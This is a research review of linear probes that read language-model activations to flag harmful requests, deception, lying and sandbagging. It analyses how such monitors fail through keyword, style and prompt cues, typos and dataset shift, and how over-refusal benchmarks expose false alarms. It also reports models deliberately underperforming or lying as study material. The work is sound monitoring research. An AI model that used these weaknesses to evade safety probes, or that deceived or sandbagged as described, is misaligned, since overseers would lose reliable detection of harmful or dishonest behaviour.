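Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious prompts learn trigger words and "instructional patterns" instead of harmfulness. They withdrew the paper in November 2025, citing errors in the experimental procedure, and posted a new version in December. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

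The probes were mainly support vector machines trained on the activations of three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a naive Bayes classifier using only short word sequences scored between 0.84 and 1.00, so the wording was often enough to predict the label.

The probes did much worse on new datasets. In one experiment, the training data were malicious questions from BeaverTailsEval and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the test data were harmful instructions from AdvBench. Probes on the last layer of each model were at least 99.5% accurate on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, but classified only 34% to 43% of the AdvBench prompts as harmful. Probes on earlier layers and on models without safety training also did much worse on AdvBench.

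To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the dangerous terms in malicious prompts with harmless ones that looked or sounded similar, keeping the grammar and word count the same. The cleaned prompts are all meant to be harmless, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe classifies as benign. (One table caption in the paper gives the opposite definition, which would reverse the finding.) On Gemma-3-4B, accuracy fell from 99% to between 23% and 30% for support vector machine, logistic regression and small MLP probes, which means they flagged at least 70% of the cleaned prompts as malicious.

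The probes still flagged most prompts after words like "bomb" had been removed, which is evidence that they weren't detecting only those words. The results fit better with probes that detect a prompt's frame. When a language model reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, the support vector machine classified 82.7% of them as benign and the MLP 90.2%.

Wang and colleagues take this recovery as evidence that the probes had learned particular instructional phrasings. But the AdvBench result suggests that these probes tend to classify unfamiliar prompts as benign, so rewording could have helped just by making the prompts less like the malicious training data. Rewording the original malicious prompts in the same way would test this. If the probes then classified those as benign too, the recovery would have little to do with the cleaned content.

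The evidence that the probes respond to trigger words comes from XSTest, a set of prompts designed to identify models that refuse too much. Its safe prompts use alarming words in harmless senses, as in the question about the Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. This is a serious problem for a filter, but a false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the probes could separate the safe prompts from their unsafe counterparts, because the unsafe ones might have scored higher still.

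Finally, the researchers asked the models directly whether prompts were malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, so the researchers concluded that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding. However, these were ordinary malicious and benign datasets, on which classifiers based on word counts also do well. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have tested their understanding better.

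### A shifted threshold or a dataset's style

AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts that score above the threshold. This accuracy can be low even when the probe usually scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 41.7% of AdvBench prompts and was 99.5% accurate on familiar data. If it also flagged 0.5% of harmless Alpaca prompts, and the scores for harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC for AdvBench against Alpaca would be 0.95.

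The same calculation changes how the results for the cleaned prompts should be interpreted. Suppose a probe flags 99% of the original malicious prompts and 70% to 77% of their cleaned versions. Under the same assumptions, an original would score higher than a cleaned prompt in 87% to 90% of pairs. The probe would then respond quite strongly to the harmful content, even though its threshold is in the wrong place for telling originals from cleaned prompts. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show why accuracy at one threshold can't establish what a probe responds to.

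Experiments that train probes on many datasets suggest that the collapse on AdvBench was avoidable. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained linear probes on a collection of 13 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. When AdvBench was left out, a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B separated AdvBench prompts from a shared pool of harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.983. Other datasets in the collection also contain direct harmful requests, which probably helped. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the AUROC was only 0.809.

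A poor threshold doesn't explain everything. A probe may also learn to recognise the style of a dataset. In the experiment with BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, each dataset had only one label, so any feature that identified the dataset also identified the label, including text length, punctuation and typical topics.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much a probe's performance depends on training with examples from the test dataset, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training. By the bell-curve conversion, this halves the separation between the classes, from about 3.7 standard deviations to 1.9. Part of the fall may be an artefact of pooling, since the 0.912 combines scores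 from probes trained on different collections, and those scores may not be on the same scale.

The activations certainly contain dataset style. A classifier trained to identify the source of each prompt was 96.6% accurate on sparse autoencoder features and 89% accurate on the raw activations. To find out which features a probe uses because of particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight w in the full probe with its weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in a probe trained without dataset i:

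retention = the lowest value of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w over all datasets i

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full probe but 0.2 after one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.1, which marks it as a likely shortcut. Negative retention means the weight changed sign. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Weights can also move between correlated features when the training data change, so low retention is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems.

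Style recognition also occurs in datasets with mixed labels. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts, where the source doesn't determine the label. Neither removing the directions that identified the datasets nor reweighting the examples closed the gap. The gap may exist because an unseen dataset contains kinds of attack that the others lack.

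### The same alarming words in both classes

XSTest can serve as training data as well as a test. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including homonyms, figurative language, historical events and questions about privacy, and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. A probe trained on both sets can't separate them well just by learning that "kill" means harm.

Tsatsos trained logistic regression probes on XSTest for four base models (models without instruction tuning). He divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type together with its unsafe contrast, and tested each probe on a group it hadn't seen. He chose the layer using only the other seven groups.

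He then trained probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a second benchmark for excessive refusals. The test set contained 1,319 "hard" prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process judged safe, 655 prompts that it judged toxic, and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives AUROCs on both benchmarks and the share of prompts each probe flagged at its default threshold of zero.

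| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | Toxic flagged | Hard flagged | Alpaca flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B probe | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B probe | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B probe | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

On XSTest, every probe beat the best text classifier in all eight groups, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. That classifier used sequences of three to five characters. Classifiers using single words or prompt length reached only 0.679 and 0.508. These results show that the activations contain information about harm that Wang and colleagues' probes either didn't learn or didn't use well. A probe could do well on their ordinary training data by relying mostly on wording and style, whereas relying on alarming words lowers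 its score on XSTest.

The text classifiers still beat chance, so XSTest doesn't remove every cue. Its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, but the surrounding words differ, and unsafe prompts may mention people more often than processes or fictional characters. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from how the language models represent related words. A probe on the input embeddings could test this.

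An experiment on a different property suggests that such knowledge may not explain the whole advantage. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict what capabilities a request calls for, on three scales. On ordinary test queries, probes on Llama-3.1-8B got all three right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a bag of words and 84.1% for a classifier on sentence embeddings from E5, a text-encoding model. On 220 queries with misleading surface words, the probes fell to 60.5%, the bag of words to 38.6% and the E5 classifier to 37.3%. E5 also represents similar words as similar, so the probes must have used something that its embeddings lacked or that the classifier couldn't extract from them. But the probes' accuracy still fell by more than 30 points, so they relied partly on surface words too.

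### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench. The text classifier's score fell by 0.09, and the probes' scores fell by between 0.09 and 0.24. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's lead fell to 0.03, and its 95% interval overlapped the text classifier's. The Qwen2.5-32B probe kept its lead of 0.20. The size of the lead therefore depends a good deal on the model, but with only one model per size, the difference can't be attributed to model size.

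The hard prompts were the main difficulty. When Tsatsos kept the same probes and toxic prompts but used ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless class, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944. A researcher who tested only against Alpaca would conclude that the probes work almost perfectly, but the OR-Bench results show that they partly respond to how harmful a request sounds.

At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the hard prompts. Nearly half of all the OR-Bench prompts that the Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe flagged were labelled safe. Some of these labels may be wrong, since they come from the benchmark's moderation process and haven't been checked against an independent standard.

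A similar problem affects probes that monitor text as the model processes it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes how such probes flag harmless expert questions for containing sensitive biological terms. It proposes a training objective that trains the probe to rely on evidence from several parts of the text before flagging it. This should help when a single term causes the false alarm, but may not when an expert question contains sensitive terms throughout.

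The same paper reports that probes trained on a base model could still detect harmful requests, with AUROCs of up to 0.989, after the model had been fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers. An encrypted request doesn't contain the original words, so the probes can't depend on their spelling. But a model that has learned to decipher "bomb" may represent the encrypted word much as it represents the plain one, so a probe could pass this test by detecting keywords after the model has decoded them.

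Tsatsos also tested whether thresholds carry over between datasets. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, which he attributes to the toxic prompts' lower scores.

Overfitting is probably part of the reason. The default threshold caught 59–81% of the toxic prompts, so the new threshold must have been higher. A threshold set on unseen XSTest prompts should have been lower than the default. With an AUROC of 0.931, a threshold halfway between two bell curves catches only about 85% of unsafe prompts, so catching 90% requires a lower one. A higher threshold makes sense if he set it on the prompts used to train the probe, whose scores are exaggerated because the probe has more dimensions than training examples. Setting the threshold on held-out XSTest prompts would separate this effect from the effect of changing datasets.

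Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after its model is trained further. The study applied each probe unchanged to two further-trained versions of its base model, one fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and one tuned to follow instructions. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the difference-in-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

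To test whether this rotation was specific to safety, he built 38 control directions from labels that have little to do with safety. For 35 of them, he split the eight groups into two sets of four in every possible way and labelled each prompt by its set. The other three used labels for whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. This resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, but it measures how much directions rotate instead of how much a probe can memorise.

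After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the safety direction had rotated slightly more than the directions from all 35 group splits in three model families, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The margins were about 0.01 in cosine, or roughly one degree. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. The safety direction's rotation is therefore not unusual. However, the 35 splits are weaker evidence than 35 independent directions would be, because they all come from the same eight group averages and their directions span at most seven dimensions.

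### Deleting the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper on the ICML website, reports the most extreme result. When the researchers removed highly predictive words, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. The paper concludes that the probes are "sophisticated keyword counters".

An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probes still separated the two classes very well after the deletion, but ranked them in the wrong order. If the signal had been lost, the AUROC would have been about 0.5.

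The deletion itself may have caused this. Predictive words occur mostly in malicious prompts, so deleting them leaves gaps mostly in those prompts. Sentences like "How can I a person?" would be rare in the training data of both the model and the probe. Suppose that malicious prompts originally score 3 on average and harmless ones −3, with a standard deviation of 1. If deleting the words lowers the malicious scores by 6 points and the broken grammar lowers them by another 2, malicious prompts average −5, below the harmless ones, and the AUROC is 0.08. The broken grammar is then a cue for the class, and the probe ranks the prompts by it.

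The probe may also have given negative weights to other features of the malicious prompts, which the keywords had outweighed. Deleting the same number of unpredictive words would show how much the broken grammar matters, especially if the researchers did it in both classes. Retraining a probe on the shortened prompts would show what information is left. Lee and Kondor avoided broken sentences by removing whole examples that contained predictive words, but this changed which examples were in the test set.

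Even a drop to 0.5 wouldn't prove that a probe counts keywords, because without the harmful verb or object, a person may not be able to tell which prompts were malicious either. The test is more informative if enough of the meaning remains, as when researchers delete "bomb" but leave a description of how to build one.

*The Illusion of Intent* also tests standard probes on pairs of malicious and benign prompts with the same vocabulary, and reports further weaknesses. These pairs are better evidence for its conclusion because both prompts are natural and the correct answer is clear. In a pilot study, training probes on such pairs substantially improved their results on same-vocabulary tests. This agrees with the XSTest results and suggests that the weakness comes partly from the usual training data.

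### Suffixes and typos

Changing where a probe reads can also improve it. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to each user message and read the activation at the end of the instruction. In one version, the instruction was to classify the input as malicious or benign. The system discards the instruction before the model replies, so the reply stays the same.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average AUROC on nine unseen datasets by 3.8 points, from about 0.90 to 0.94. Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised it by 3.6 points. An unrelated fact about the ocean did not help. The malicious-or-benign version raised the average by 3.2 points in a Gemma model and 0.6 in a Qwen model, which had less room for improvement.

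Naming the classes mattered more at a strict threshold. With 1% false alarms allowed, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of malicious prompts without a suffix, 51% with the "malicious or benign" suffix and about 22% with "A or B". David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. Different attack datasets can share vocabulary, so a word classifier tested on the same unseen datasets would be a useful comparison.

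They also tested a difference-in-means direction, leaving out one source of attacks at a time. Without a suffix, its AUROC on the omitted source was 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen, but only 0.74 in Gemma. Adding any suffix raised the Gemma result to about 0.93. Without a suffix, Gemma's attack directions from different sources were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. The classification suffixes raised that average to 0.90. Whether a model has a single "malicious direction" can therefore depend on which token the researcher examines.

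Adding typos reverses the same-words design, since it changes the characters and keeps the meaning. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from 29 datasets, then made about three small errors in each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop. A probe that read the last token of the message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the errors and 85.4% with them, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. The two results are consistent, because if the scores for malicious and benign prompts formed bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs would correspond to catch rates of 96% and 87%.

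This doesn't show that the probe depended on keywords. A typo changes the activation most at the misspelled token, and the effect fades within about ten tokens, so typos near the end of a message disturb a probe that reads there, whichever words are misspelled. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. Adding a fixed suffix and reading at its end cut the loss to 0.6 points, while the loss after training on misspelled prompts was 3.7 points. Misspelling the keywords themselves is a more direct test. David and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on AdvBench in which this lowered probe accuracy from about 95% to 80%.

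New datasets reduced the probe's performance more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets that contained both classes, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even without typos and with the threshold recalibrated for each dataset. The suffix raised this to 47.2%.

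## Reading the controls together

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) applied all three controls to one task, with the same training and test data throughout. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations from a crowdsourced dataset, 400 for each of ten emotions. For example, "Passing of my mother" has the label "devastated". They ran each description through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and averaged the activations over the description's tokens. They then trained probes on 3,200 descriptions to predict the emotion, and chose layer 11 by cross-validation on those descriptions. The table gives accuracy on the other 800.

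| Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Nearest class average, layer 11 | 52.1 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

With 800 descriptions, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so 10.6% is no better than guessing. The procedure is therefore unlikely to be leaking test labels into training. This result doesn't measure memorisation, because every description has its own label.

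TF-IDF uses only the words in each description and achieves most of the probe's improvement over chance, 44.6 points compared with 53.6. It does well because people often name the feeling or come close to it ("I was scared"). The probe scores 63.6 − 54.6 = 9.0 points higher than TF-IDF, a difference of 72 descriptions.

Bollepally and colleagues give no interval for this margin, but we estimate a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points if the two classifiers' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes probably overlap, since the same descriptions were hard for both, and this narrows the interval. For example, it would be about 6 to 12 points if exactly one classifier were right on a quarter of the descriptions. The margin is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which descriptions were tested. The probe also reached 58.7% when trained on a quarter of the data, which is higher than TF-IDF reached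 with all of it.

The probe on the input embeddings did no better than TF-IDF, so word similarity alone doesn't explain the margin. The layers between the embeddings and the probed layer must have added something, most likely information about how the words combine.

Assigning each description to the nearest class average, which is the difference-in-means method for more than two classes, was 2.5 points less accurate than TF-IDF. The probe's advantage over TF-IDF therefore depends on its fitted weights, which may cancel correlated noise or exploit a quirk of the dataset. The rest of the study measures emotion in the model's responses along directions built from the class averages, not along the probe's weights. Its main finding from those measurements, that responses express the user's emotion less strongly than the user's message does, depends on directions that may separate emotions no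 better than TF-IDF does.

The probe's margin over TF-IDF also varies widely between emotions. The probe scored 98.0% at telling "furious" from "grateful", and TF-IDF scored 87.5%. At telling "afraid" from "terrified", the probe scored 60.3% and TF-IDF 61.4%. The results support the claim that layer 11 contains information about some emotions beyond what the words provide, but not that it distinguishes fear from terror better than the words do.

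### Four invented results

The AUROCs below are invented. They are for a harmful-request probe and its controls, all tested on held-out prompts.

| What stands out | Probe | Difference-in-means | Words | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words do badly | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Words do well | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Difference-in-means does badly | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
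| Shuffled labels beat chance | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the vocabulary-only classifier does badly and both probes do well, the activations most likely contain information about harm, or something close to it, that word counts lack. Alternatively, the baseline may be weak because it missed rare words or discarded punctuation. Adding a probe on the input embeddings and a classifier on character sequences would test this. If they also score about 0.60, the remaining alternative is that the probes detect a property that depends on context but isn't harm, such as whether the model is about to refuse. Ruling this out requires new prompts where that property and harm don't occur together, such as harmless requests that the model refuses.

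If the vocabulary-only classifier scores 0.94, the probe probably relies on words too, but it may instead have learned to detect harm. The next test is to run both, without retraining, on harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words. If the word classifier falls to 0.55 but the probe stays at 0.90, the probe has learned more than keywords. If both fall, the model may still represent harm, and retraining the probe on such prompts could reveal this, as it did with XSTest.

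A difference-in-means score of 0.62 next to a probe score of 0.95 is harder to interpret. If the two classes form bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to separations of 0.4 and 2.3 standard deviations. The most likely cause of the gap is noise that plain averages can't remove, particularly from a few very large coordinates. However, logistic regression may instead be using a small but consistent formatting cue, like the missing full stop in the earlier example. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation and recomputing the averages shows whether large coordinates caused the gap. It can't rule out a formatting cue, because rescaling also magnifies small, consistent shifts. Ruling that out requires prompts whose formatting isn't correlated with the label.

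A score of 0.60 with shuffled labels usually points to a fault in the procedure, most likely that the layer was chosen by its test score. As calculated earlier, this can produce about 0.60 on a small test set. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the best layers averaged about 0.56 with shuffled labels. The real score of 0.95 would then be somewhat too high but still far above chance. (Subtracting 0.10 from it would overcorrect, because scores vary less near the top of the range.) A leak of test labels into training would be more serious, since it could account for much more of the 0.95. To distinguish the two, one can choose the layer using only the training data and repeat the shuffling many times. An average that returns to 0.50 would suggest that layer selection was the cause, while one that stays at 0.60 would suggest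 a leak. The only exception is a control that gives random labels to whole templates, where 0.60 would measure memorisation.

### Running the comparison

Most of these ambiguities are easier to prevent than to resolve afterwards. The order of the steps matters because a mistake in an early step affects every later score.

1. Split the data by group. Prompts from the same template, scenario or writer all go into either the training set or the test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves entire types of scenario out of training, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a recurring event.

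2. Choose the layer, token position and penalty using the training data only. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models that decide whether to intervene, does this by nesting the choice of layer inside the training split. The inner validation sets should keep groups together too, or the choice will favour layers that make templates easy to recognise.

3. Fit every baseline on the same splits, with as much tuning as the probe gets. For word and format cues, *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences, in addition to a control with random labels. A default TF-IDF classifier seldom meets that standard.

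4. Report a paired interval for each difference between the probe and a baseline. To get one, draw test groups at random with replacement, score both classifiers on the same draw, record the difference, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Separate intervals for the two scores can overlap even when the probe is clearly better, because hard prompts lower both scores together. With only four or five test groups, no such interval is reliable, and the study needs more groups.

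5. Repeat the comparison on data from another source without retraining anything. The baselines have to be part of this test. If the probe falls from 0.95 to 0.80 while words fall from 0.94 to 0.55, the drop is good news for the probe.

The number of shuffles in a random-label control determines the smallest p-value it can give. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how Pythia-160M changes during training, used 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A result could reach the 5% level only if it scored higher than all 20 shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

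The same study shuffled labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface properties. This shows how much of a probe's score those properties could explain, just as Mehrafarin and Konstas's shuffling within positions does for position. For a probe of harmful requests, one could shuffle labels among prompts of similar length and format.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* adds another control, a probe on a random projection of the activations. The paper notes that this probe should score above chance because the projection keeps part of the original information. The control measures how well the probe does on compressed activations, so a high score doesn't indicate a problem.

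### Cues that the controls miss

Deception probes show what can go wrong even with these precautions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the training examples came from models told to be honest or deceptive, while the tests included scenarios, such as insider trading, in which the model deceived without being told to.

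One of these probes is trained on true facts, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and reads activations at the fact's tokens. A word classifier given only the facts has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because both classes contain the same facts. If it is also given the instructions, its AUROC is 1, because a single word separates the classes. The instruction influences the activations at the later tokens, so the fair baseline includes it. Reporting only the baseline without the instruction would wrongly suggest that the dataset has no word cues.

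*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes, compared with 2.5% for the training data. It concludes that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But changing the system prompt changes its wording as well as any intent it creates, so probes that respond to the wording would produce the same result.

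Probes may also use the topic of a conversation as a cue. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can detect deception-related topics rather than deception, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. Gupta and colleagues tested two of the probes on responses they considered honest, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive, though, as with XSTest, real deception might have scored higher still. The rehearsed line is a better test for topic cues than sarcasm or the game, because those involve deliberate falsehoods and would also be flagged by a probe that detects falsehood rather than topic.

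Format may also matter. An informal replication ran the dialogues released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on examples of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging examples, even in the smallest model. Probes trained on role-playing dialogues had AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging examples, so they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones.

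The sandbagging data consist of multiple-choice answers, while the role-playing data are free-form conversations. Some feature, perhaps of style or length, apparently correlates with deception in the conversations but with honesty in the multiple-choice answers. The small models also didn't write any of this text, so a near-perfect score from one of them suggests that the answers themselves contain cues to the label. A word classifier trained on the answers could test this, but it could miss a cue that depends on position within the answer.

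### When the prompt gives away the label

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these cues with a larger set of tests. It uses 8,916 answers from three models, which answered each question truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The system prompt alone therefore predicted whether an answer was true. To remove this cue, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt and ran the probes again.

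They also built a test in which true answers violate an instruction. When asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. The table gives AUROCs for five probes on Llama-3.3-70B. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true answer as more truthful than every false one.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Wrong answers follow the instruction |
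|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus more facts and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Three of the probes did worse once both answers followed the same prompt, and two of them fell below chance. They may have relied on the prompt. But as von Klinski and colleagues point out, the change also meant that the false answer after the flat-earther's prompt was both the more likely one and the one that followed the instructions. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure how much a probe depended on the prompt.

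The probe trained on true and false statements best shows how a probe could pass all three controls without isolating truth. Its data include Marks and Tegmark's city statements, on which a word classifier would probably score near chance because the countries are balanced. A probe trained on shuffled labels would also score near chance, and a difference-in-means probe should do well. But the original probe's AUROC was only 0.105 when the wrong answers were the ones that followed the instruction. In its training data, the user had asked the model to state a fact, so the true statements were also the ones that followed the instruction. Word counts can't capture whether a statement follows an instruction, because that depends on how the two relate. Following the instruction also contributes to the class averages just as truth does, so a difference-in-means probe would pick up both.

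Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding training questions on which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The resulting probe passed all three of their confounder tests, including one for likelihood and one for what a character privately believes. They found this unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate these properties from truth. The probe's score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is stronger evidence, because those answers are much less like its training data.

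Passing several such tests doesn't rule out other confounders. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confounder tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some property that the tests didn't cover must have distorted its scores.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe may pass every control and work on new data even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that success at detecting deception does not always match success at controlling it. Similarly, the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's truth probes was a poor predictor of their effect on a model's answers.

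The standard way to test whether a model uses a probe's direction is to remove that direction from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can give both false positives and false negatives. The experiments used small networks trained on tasks with a known internal state. In one task, parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. In another, it reports how many brackets are open.

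The random-label control was unusually careful. Jiang gave each string the complete sequence of labels from another string, which preserves how common each label is at each position and how labels follow one another. Probes trained on these labels scored within 0.3 points of what position alone predicts, while probes on the real labels were almost perfectly accurate on parity and brackets. (A word-count control would have been less reassuring for brackets, because the number of open brackets is just the opening brackets minus the closing ones.)

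Jiang then removed the component of each activation h along the probe's direction w, scaled to length one:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Altering the activations reduced the networks' accuracy by almost nothing on parity but by close to a third on brackets. When Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activations, it was about as accurate as the old one in 58 of 60 runs. The probe's information was still there, so neither result shows whether the networks needed it, though the usual interpretation would be that they use it for brackets and not for parity.

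Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same label twice, h = (y, y). A probe can read y from the first coordinate alone, and removing that direction leaves (0, y). If the network also uses the first coordinate, it fails even though y is still available in the second. If it uses the second, its output doesn't change, even though it may depend completely on y.

Removing the difference in means may be a remedy, though Jiang doesn't try it. In this example, the difference points along (1, 1), so removing it deletes both copies. By the erasure theorem discussed earlier, removing this one direction is enough to prevent any linear probe from recovering a yes-or-no label, as long as the class averages are accurate. A label with more classes, such as the number of open brackets, requires removing all the directions in which the class averages differ.

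Jiang instead removed one probe direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. For parity and a third task, which requires tracking the order of three objects, this reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 4%. The networks seem to depend on the information, although removing a single direction had suggested otherwise.

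This evidence is strong but not conclusive. Parity usually took more than 60 directions, and some of them may have contained other information the network needs. Random directions don't control for this, because they weren't selected for their relation to the task. Removing only the difference in means would disturb the network less, and refitting the probe would show whether the removal had worked.

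Linear erasure can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. In one run, a new probe had 51.4% accuracy on parity after 23 directions were removed, but the network solved the task as well as before. In larger pretrained models, the method also rarely removed everything a linear probe could read. Probe accuracy fell to chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 runs.

Replacing an activation can reveal an influence that deleting a direction misses. Jiang fine-tuned the pretrained model Mamba-130M on parity. Removing the probe's direction at the last layer reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. One layer earlier, Jiang replaced the whole activation at one position with the activation from a different string. This moved the model's output 97.5% of the way to its output for that string, so the activation at that position almost determined the answer.

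The layer where a probe is most accurate may be the wrong place to test whether the model uses the probe's direction. On brackets, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In Mamba-130M, the corresponding layers were 23 and 19. A causal test should therefore cover all the layers, even if the probe will run at only one.
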